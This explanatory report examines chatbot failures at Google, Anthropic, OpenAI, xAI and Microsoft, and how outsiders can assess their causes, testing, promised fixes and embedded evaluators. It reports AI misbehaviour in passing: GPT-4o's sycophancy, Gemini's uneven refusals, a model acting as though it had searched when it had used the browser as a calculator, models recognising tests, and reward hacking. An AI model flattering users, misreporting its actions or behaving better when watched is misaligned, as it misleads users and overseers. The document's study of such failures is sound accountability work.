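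The refusals are harder to explain, because general caution should have affected requests for every ethnic group about equally. If Gemini mostly refused to draw white people, as users complained, Raghavan's explanation needs an additional cause, such as training examples that made those requests look riskier than others. Outsiders could have tested whether the refusals were uneven by requesting the same scene hundreds of times and changing only the ethnic group. The pause was sensible, but it ended their chance to run that test. Even an uneven result would have left the motive unclear, since developers worried about racist pictures might have caused the imbalance by accident.

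Raghavan's post is good evidence for the details that embarrassed Google, but weaker evidence of what its staff intended. He did not publish the tuning instructions or describe any pre-launch tests. "Tuned" could mean that Google trained the model differently or that other software rewrote users' requests, and he did not say which.

### Claude's bad August

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude had become worse. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a post on the blog I Like Kill Nerds, described "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions" in Claude Code. Some users suspected that Anthropic was throttling Claude, secretly giving them a weaker service to save computing power. The company had an obvious motive, because powerful models are expensive to run.

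Anthropic denied this. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on September 17, attributed the decline entirely to software faults and insisted that the company never lowers quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load". It described three faults that overlapped:

- From August 5, Anthropic's software sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29 a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers made it much worse, and during the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%.
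- On August 25 engineers installed a faulty setting on some servers. The model then occasionally picked very unlikely words, so a person who asked a question in English might find Thai in the reply.
- In late August engineers rewrote the code that chooses each next word. They removed an older repair because they thought they had fixed its cause, and exposed a deeper fault that could make the software miss the likeliest word.

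The complaints about lost context and poor edits fitted throttling as well as they fitted these faults. The timing slightly favored throttling, since reports jumped on the day Anthropic changed how it managed its traffic. The stray Thai text was harder to explain by throttling, because a company that wanted to save money would have little reason to make its chatbot switch alphabets mid-sentence.

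Users also gave conflicting reports, and the routing fault is a good explanation for this. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The same server was then likely to handle their next messages too, so one person could repeatedly get poor responses while a colleague noticed nothing.

The postmortem is fairly strong evidence. In it, Anthropic admits that its tests had "critical gaps", gives dates and percentages, and includes code that reproduces part of the third fault. Programmers could use the code to confirm that this fault was real, but not to rule out that someone had throttled Claude. No outside investigator has examined Anthropic's servers. Still, the faults are enough to explain the complaints without assuming a secret policy.

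Even Anthropic, with its code and server records, had trouble tracing the behavior to its cause. Its privacy rules limited when engineers could read users' conversations, and staff did not at first connect the August 29 complaints with the server change made that day. They never managed to reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 had a different mix of causes, but as with Gemini, part of what users suspected was true. Anthropic later blamed three changes, one of them deliberate. On March 4 it had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort because long reasoning made the program appear frozen. In its own tests, the lower setting had given much faster answers with slightly lower intelligence, and a message in the product told users about the change. The bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning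 probably also made people reach their usage limits sooner, which could easily have looked like throttling. Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is defensible, since it had not altered the models themselves, but it had knowingly accepted slightly worse answers by default.

### How far behavior can move the odds

A chatbot's behavior rarely settles whether a company made it worse on purpose. Suppose that in 1,000 incidents where a chatbot suddenly gets worse, 200 are deliberate and 800 are accidental. A certain pattern of bad answers appears in 90% of the deliberate cases and 60% of the accidental ones, which makes 180 deliberate cases and 480 accidental ones. Somebody who sees the pattern should therefore raise the probability of a deliberate cause from 20% to 180/660, or about 27%.

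Now suppose an internal record turns up, such as a memo with instructions for engineers to use a cheaper model at busy times. Among incidents with the pattern, such a memo exists in 80% of the deliberate cases and 5% of the accidental ones, where somebody may have proposed the idea and managers rejected it. That leaves 144 deliberate cases and 24 accidental ones, so the probability that the behavior was deliberate rises to 144/168, or about 86%.

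The memo is much stronger evidence than the bad answers because it is 16 times as likely under one explanation as under the other, while the bad answers are only 1.5 times as likely. Ten screenshots of the same bad answers won't make up the difference if one fault produced them all, because the other nine add almost no evidence about whether the behavior was deliberate. Treating the ten as independent would mean multiplying the odds by 1.5 ten times, which would wrongly give a probability of about 94%.

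The conclusion also depends on the starting figure. The same pattern moves someone who started at 5% to about 7%, and someone who started at 60% to about 69%. This is roughly what happened with Gemini. People who already distrusted Google saw the pictures as proof of a political program, people who trusted it saw a clumsy mistake, and the pictures gave neither group much reason to change its mind.

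### Why a viral failure does not prove that nobody tested

Tests before release can easily miss a fault that appears once in 1,000 conversations, and are much more likely to miss rarer ones. If the public has a million conversations a day, a fault that appears once in 100,000 will occur about ten times a day, and one of the ten people who see it may well post it. A company that tested 10,000 similar conversations before launch would have about a 90% chance (0.99999^10,000) of missing the fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the company would need to test about 300,000 conversations.

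Researchers at the companies have worked on this problem. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a chatbot may answer the same question safely hundreds of times and then give a dangerous answer. They therefore estimate the probability, *p*, that a test question will produce a dangerous answer, rather than only recording whether it did. They then use the ten riskiest questions in a small test to predict the highest risk in a much larger set. This works because −log(−log *p*) for the riskiest question rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure, which is useful but imprecise.

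*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested a new model on real conversations. Researchers took conversations that people had held with an older model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They compared this simulation with the company's existing tests, made from prompts that had caused trouble before. For types of misbehavior whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and where the two methods could be compared, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The existing tests did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. So a company can test a model carefully and still not know whether a fault will become more or less common after release.

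The simulation also underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, apparently because the test setup did not match the live product closely enough.

Chatbots can also recognize tests. When the same researchers showed GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations, it classified at least 98.9% of the conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in real use, no matter how many questions the company asks.

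A fault can get through many checks. The bug that made Claude Code forget its reasoning got past human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of those. Before Bing's launch, Microsoft tested it with a program that played a hostile user, but Parakhin tweeted that the program was less creative than real people and "very nice by default".

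This calculation doesn't excuse every company, because it applies to rare faults and some of the best-known ones were common. If Gemini got even half of its historical pictures wrong (another invented figure), a tester who asked for ten would have had less than one chance in 1,000 of seeing no mistake. Google probably either did not try such requests or tried them and launched anyway.

### Screenshots, hindsight and convenient explanations

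The conversations people see online are a poor sample of what a chatbot does. In the example of a million conversations a day, suppose users post half of the ten faulty ones and only one in 200,000 of the ordinary ones. They will post about five of each, so a reader will see the fault in half of the posted conversations, although it occurs in 0.001% of all conversations.

Some examples are also misleading. Anyone can leave out the prompt, as Tay's users could, or use a browser's built-in tools to rewrite the text on a page before taking a screenshot. A good check is for someone else to ask a neutral question and see whether the chatbot gives the same answer, though failing to reproduce a rare fault proves little.

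In hindsight, a company can seem to have known more than it did. Suppose staff feel vaguely uneasy before 40 of 100 launches, and five launches go badly, four of them after such a warning. A reporter who investigates the failures will find that managers ignored a warning in 80% of them, which sounds damning. But the managers had received 40 warnings, and 36 of those launches went fine. They still had a reason to listen, because a launch with a warning was six times as likely to fail as one without. For the same reason, the testers who felt that something was off about GPT-4o deserved a few more days, but their unease was less decisive at the time than it looks now.

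After the Claude Code failure, Anthropic had its newest model, Opus 4.7, review the faulty change. It found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.7 had been given the right change and all the related code, and Anthropic did not release the model until three weeks after the bug went live.

Companies have the opposite bias. Microsoft blamed long conversations, Google blamed tuning and Anthropic blamed bugs, all less damaging explanations than a deliberate policy or an ignored warning. These explanations may still be true, since software often goes wrong. But a bare denial is almost no evidence of innocence, because a guilty company would probably issue one too. If every innocent company denies the charge and 90% of guilty ones do, a denial lowers the probability in the earlier example only from 27% to 25%. A detailed account deserves more weight when employees or customers could catch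 the company in a lie. For instance, Anthropic's percentages for Amazon's and Google's cloud services concerned systems that other companies also ran.

### What outsiders can still conclude

Whatever the cause, a genuine and complete transcript proves that the company's safeguards did not stop the behavior on that occasion. A fault that is very common in repeated trials is strong evidence that the company's tests did not cover it or that a bad result did not block the launch. Outsiders usually need records or testimony to tell which.

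Even without a company's private data, outside researchers can roughly estimate how often a fault occurs. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent conversations. Outside researchers could use the same method to check a company's claim that a fault is extremely rare.

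Details that fit one explanation much better than the others are more useful for finding a cause than any number of examples that fit them all. Stray Thai words in a chatbot's replies pointed to a software fault, and Grok's sudden, repeated references to South Africa pointed to its instructions. Outsiders can use such details to identify the part of the system that failed, but they can seldom tell who changed it or why.

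Outsiders can also judge how quickly a company responds, because complaints and public replies are dated. Claude's users were reporting problems in early August. About a month later, Anthropic posted a notice that a fault had affected Sonnet 4 since August 5. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) recorded the notice on September 9. The blogger who called this "weeks too late" was right, whatever had caused the decline.

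## Whether the promised fixes were carried out

After each scandal, the company promised to test its chatbot better or control it more tightly. By December 2026, outsiders could confirm that some of this work had been done, mostly the parts the companies had chosen to publish. They still had to rely almost entirely on the companies' word about whether the promises on who can stop a release or edit a live prompt had been kept.

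### OpenAI's tests for flattery

In its May 2025 postmortem, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. Three months later, it published results from one such test alongside GPT-5. The company had its models answer a fixed set of messages resembling real ChatGPT traffic, then scored the answers for sycophancy (lower is better). The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main version 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040. In early trials with real users, the main version gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

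So OpenAI kept this promise, at least for that release. However, the figures are its own, and it had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. This is a sensible way to reduce flattery, but it repeats a weakness of the April update, which OpenAI had trained on users' approval and then judged partly by it. A model trained on a sycophancy score may learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery the scorer recognizes.

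Independent tests suggest that sycophancy is still a problem. All 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested in 2026 became more sycophantic when they had a profile of the user. A test that used only single messages without a profile would miss this effect. The study did not compare OpenAI's models before and after the promised fixes, so it cannot show how much the company improved.

OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. In August 2025 it did announce a subtle change, which made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it was too formal. The company said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, but it gave no scores. Still, the announcement suggests that OpenAI was running the new test on small updates as well as big launches.

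OpenAI's promise of better offline evaluations also led to a study that outsiders can read, in which Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with a new model. The study showed weaknesses in OpenAI's existing tests, and it is more believable because that result is awkward for the company. But having a better test does not commit OpenAI to act on a bad result.

The company did make that commitment separately, when it promised to treat bad behavior as a reason to block a launch. Outsiders can't check whether it kept the promise, but the company's own records should offer evidence by now. Before the April failure, it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, or about one every ten weeks. If updates continued at a similar pace, a working approval rule would have produced many signed decisions, and probably a few launches delayed by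 a tester's objection.

### xAI's three remedies

xAI promised in May 2025 to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its review of changes and staff a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers.

xAI has published prompts, and not just in the weeks after the scandal. Zheng and colleagues used an official prompt for Grok 4.1 Fast in their 2026 study. But the published collection lacked the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025, so readers can't rely on it to rule out hidden instructions.

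The July failure also tested the monitoring promise, because Grok's account on X stayed up for about 16 hours after the faulty update. A team on duty all night should have seen the bad posts before morning, when xAI says its staff noticed them. xAI has not said whether it had yet to hire the team, the team was watching but missed the posts, or somebody saw them but lacked the authority to switch Grok off.

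There is no comparable evidence of whether xAI kept its promise of stricter review. The July fault came from an update to code around the model, and xAI described it as a mistake, not as another case of someone bypassing a check. The new review may have covered prompts but not the code that assembles them, or it may have covered both and a reviewer approved the update without noticing the old instructions.

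### Sorting the promises

Some promises are hard to check because the evidence is private, and others because they are vaguely worded. OpenAI, for example, said it would add an early "alpha" test "in some cases", so it could run one such test, or none for years, without breaking its promise.

| Promise | Who can check it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will test for sycophancy | Outsiders, when it publishes results | Scores published with GPT-5 |
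| OpenAI will announce even subtle updates | Outsiders, but only for changes they notice | It announced GPT-5's warmer tone |
| Bad behavior can block an OpenAI launch | Only the company | Its approval records would show this |
| Hands-on testing will count for more at OpenAI | Nobody, because "more" has no measure | None possible |
| OpenAI will hold "alpha" tests in some cases | Volunteers would know of a test, but no absence would break the promise | None needed to comply |
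| xAI will publish Grok's prompts | Outsiders, in part | Published, but incomplete in July 2025 |
| xAI will add checks on prompt changes | Only the company | Its change records would show this |
| xAI will watch Grok around the clock | Mostly the company | The slow response in July 2025 counts against it |
| Microsoft and OpenAI will review powerful models before release | Only the two companies | Microsoft skipped the review in India in 2022 |

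Microsoft's case differs from the others because the rule existed before the failure. Microsoft later described the Deployment Safety Board to the British government without mentioning the lapse in India, so a published description of a review process is weak evidence that the company follows it. A list of models, with the date of each review and the date ordinary users first got access, would show whether Microsoft has followed the rule since.

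### Incidents that companies must report

Two laws now require AI developers to report certain incidents to governments. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act puts similar duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many tasks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with both.

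SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. The law is mainly about catastrophes. OpenAI's framework covers harms such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The framework lists four types of risk: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model.

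An ordinary chatbot fault would nearly always fall outside this. Flattery, insults and sexualized photographs are not on the list. Harmful manipulation sounds closer, but OpenAI uses the term mainly for things like influence operations and election interference, and calls its approach to them "exploratory". If an update drove 60 people to suicide in separate conversations, it would be a stretch to argue that this was one incident, and the company would be the first to decide whether to make that argument against itself.

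The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, counting an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one person's death or to serious harm to someone's health. Praising bad business plans would not qualify, but helping persuade a user to stop taking essential medication might. Companies can, however, dispute that their chatbot caused the harm. OpenAI denies in court that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and a company that takes this view of a case has little reason to report it as a serious incident.

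Even when a company does report, the public may not learn much, because the reports go to officials and California exempts them from public records requests. The reports are still useful because they give a regulator a dated account from the company while the events are recent, which the regulator can compare with what the company later says publicly.

OpenAI's framework lists user feedback, support tickets and notification from the press among the ways the company may learn of an incident. Staff must then assess how serious it is and tell the right teams. As written, the process would now send a complaint like the one Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's forum in 2022 to someone whose job is to classify it, but this helps only if the person reading the support ticket recognizes that it describes an incident.

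### METR at Anthropic

Some evaluators now work inside the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic reasoned that publishing some material relevant to its safety work would help criminals or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment, desks and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

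Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that embedded evaluators should "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. That could include checking whether Anthropic runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, as it promised in April 2026. It is debatable whether that promise is a *safety* commitment, because the faults that prompted it made a programming assistant worse without endangering anyone. METR's first big report after the announcement covered a different subject, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

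In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

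The earlier terms were stricter, but Anthropic redacted nothing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it. The three METR reviewers had worked only from an internal Anthropic report, so they had much less access to confidential information. Evaluators with deeper access will learn more that they cannot repeat, so readers will have to take more of their reasoning on trust.

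Accounts of what Anthropic may remove also differ. EconoTimes describes redactions limited to predefined categories of sensitive information, though Anthropic decides what belongs in them. METR wrote that, for its November report, the company had the right to redact *any* non-public information. The accounts may differ because the November assessment had its own terms. The distinction would matter greatly for a chatbot fault, because an embarrassing email about a launch is non-public but may not be sensitive in any other way.

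Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those people. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also revoke whatever authority METR has.

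The second objection is right that METR cannot make Anthropic delay or fix a model. But many of the questions left over from the chatbot scandals are about what happened inside a company, such as whether it ran a test or whether a manager overruled a warning. To answer them, an evaluator needs access to the records and freedom to report what they contain, more than the power to enforce changes. The social ties are a more serious problem for this work, because readers who cannot see the redacted evidence have to rely on the evaluators' judgment.

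### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman also promised employee-like access in September 2026. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR and three other organizations. The pilots fall short of Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

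Most of the work has little to do with the faults that ordinary users notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that METR will start by looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The fourth organization, Goodfire, will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

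The review by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is the most relevant to the chatbot cases. For six weeks from early December, its staff will assess how well a selection of the tests that OpenAI uses to judge models after post-training detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system to get a high score). They will also see many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. A test for sycophancy would suit this review, if OpenAI includes one in the selection.

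The flattering update of April 2025 is a useful case for judging these terms. The employees' Slack channel about sycophancy was the clearest sign that they had recognized the problem. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors has access to the company's Slack and that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees.

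Suppose one of the testers had nevertheless told Apollo about the warning. If OpenAI had not approved that person in advance, Apollo would have had to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo could then have published what it heard only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI had declined to confirm it, Apollo could have reported the refusal and how this limited Apollo's conclusions, but readers would not have learned what the tester said. A newspaper reporter is not bound by these rules, which is partly why the New York Times could describe the channel.

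The terms are even less helpful for checking whether bad behavior now blocks a launch. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That would include a version that failed its review and was never released, so Transluce could not publish its test results to show that OpenAI had kept its word. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's directors would at least be better informed than they were about India in 2022.

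OpenAI can also ask the assessors to remove confidential information. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's assurance that OpenAI may not do so merely because a finding is unfavorable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. A delay protects users when the problem is a security hole, because publication would tell attackers how to get in. The case for waiting is weaker when a chatbot flatters people, since users who know about the fault can discount its praise. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* similarly treats flaws that affect users' wellbeing separately from security vulnerabilities.

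Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has warned that evaluators who test only a model may miss the effect of the software around it, EconoTimes reports. Grok's instructions about South Africa and the bug that made Claude Code forget its reasoning were both outside the model. OpenAI's assessors may get source code as well as models, training data and monitoring systems, but none of their four assignments covers who can edit ChatGPT's system prompt or who approves a launch.

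OpenAI tells its critics that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its spokeswoman told NPR that assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz faults the company for falling short of Altman's pledge but also points out that nobody was forcing it to let anyone in. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027 and will publish a list of what it asked to see in the pilot, with OpenAI's answer to each request.
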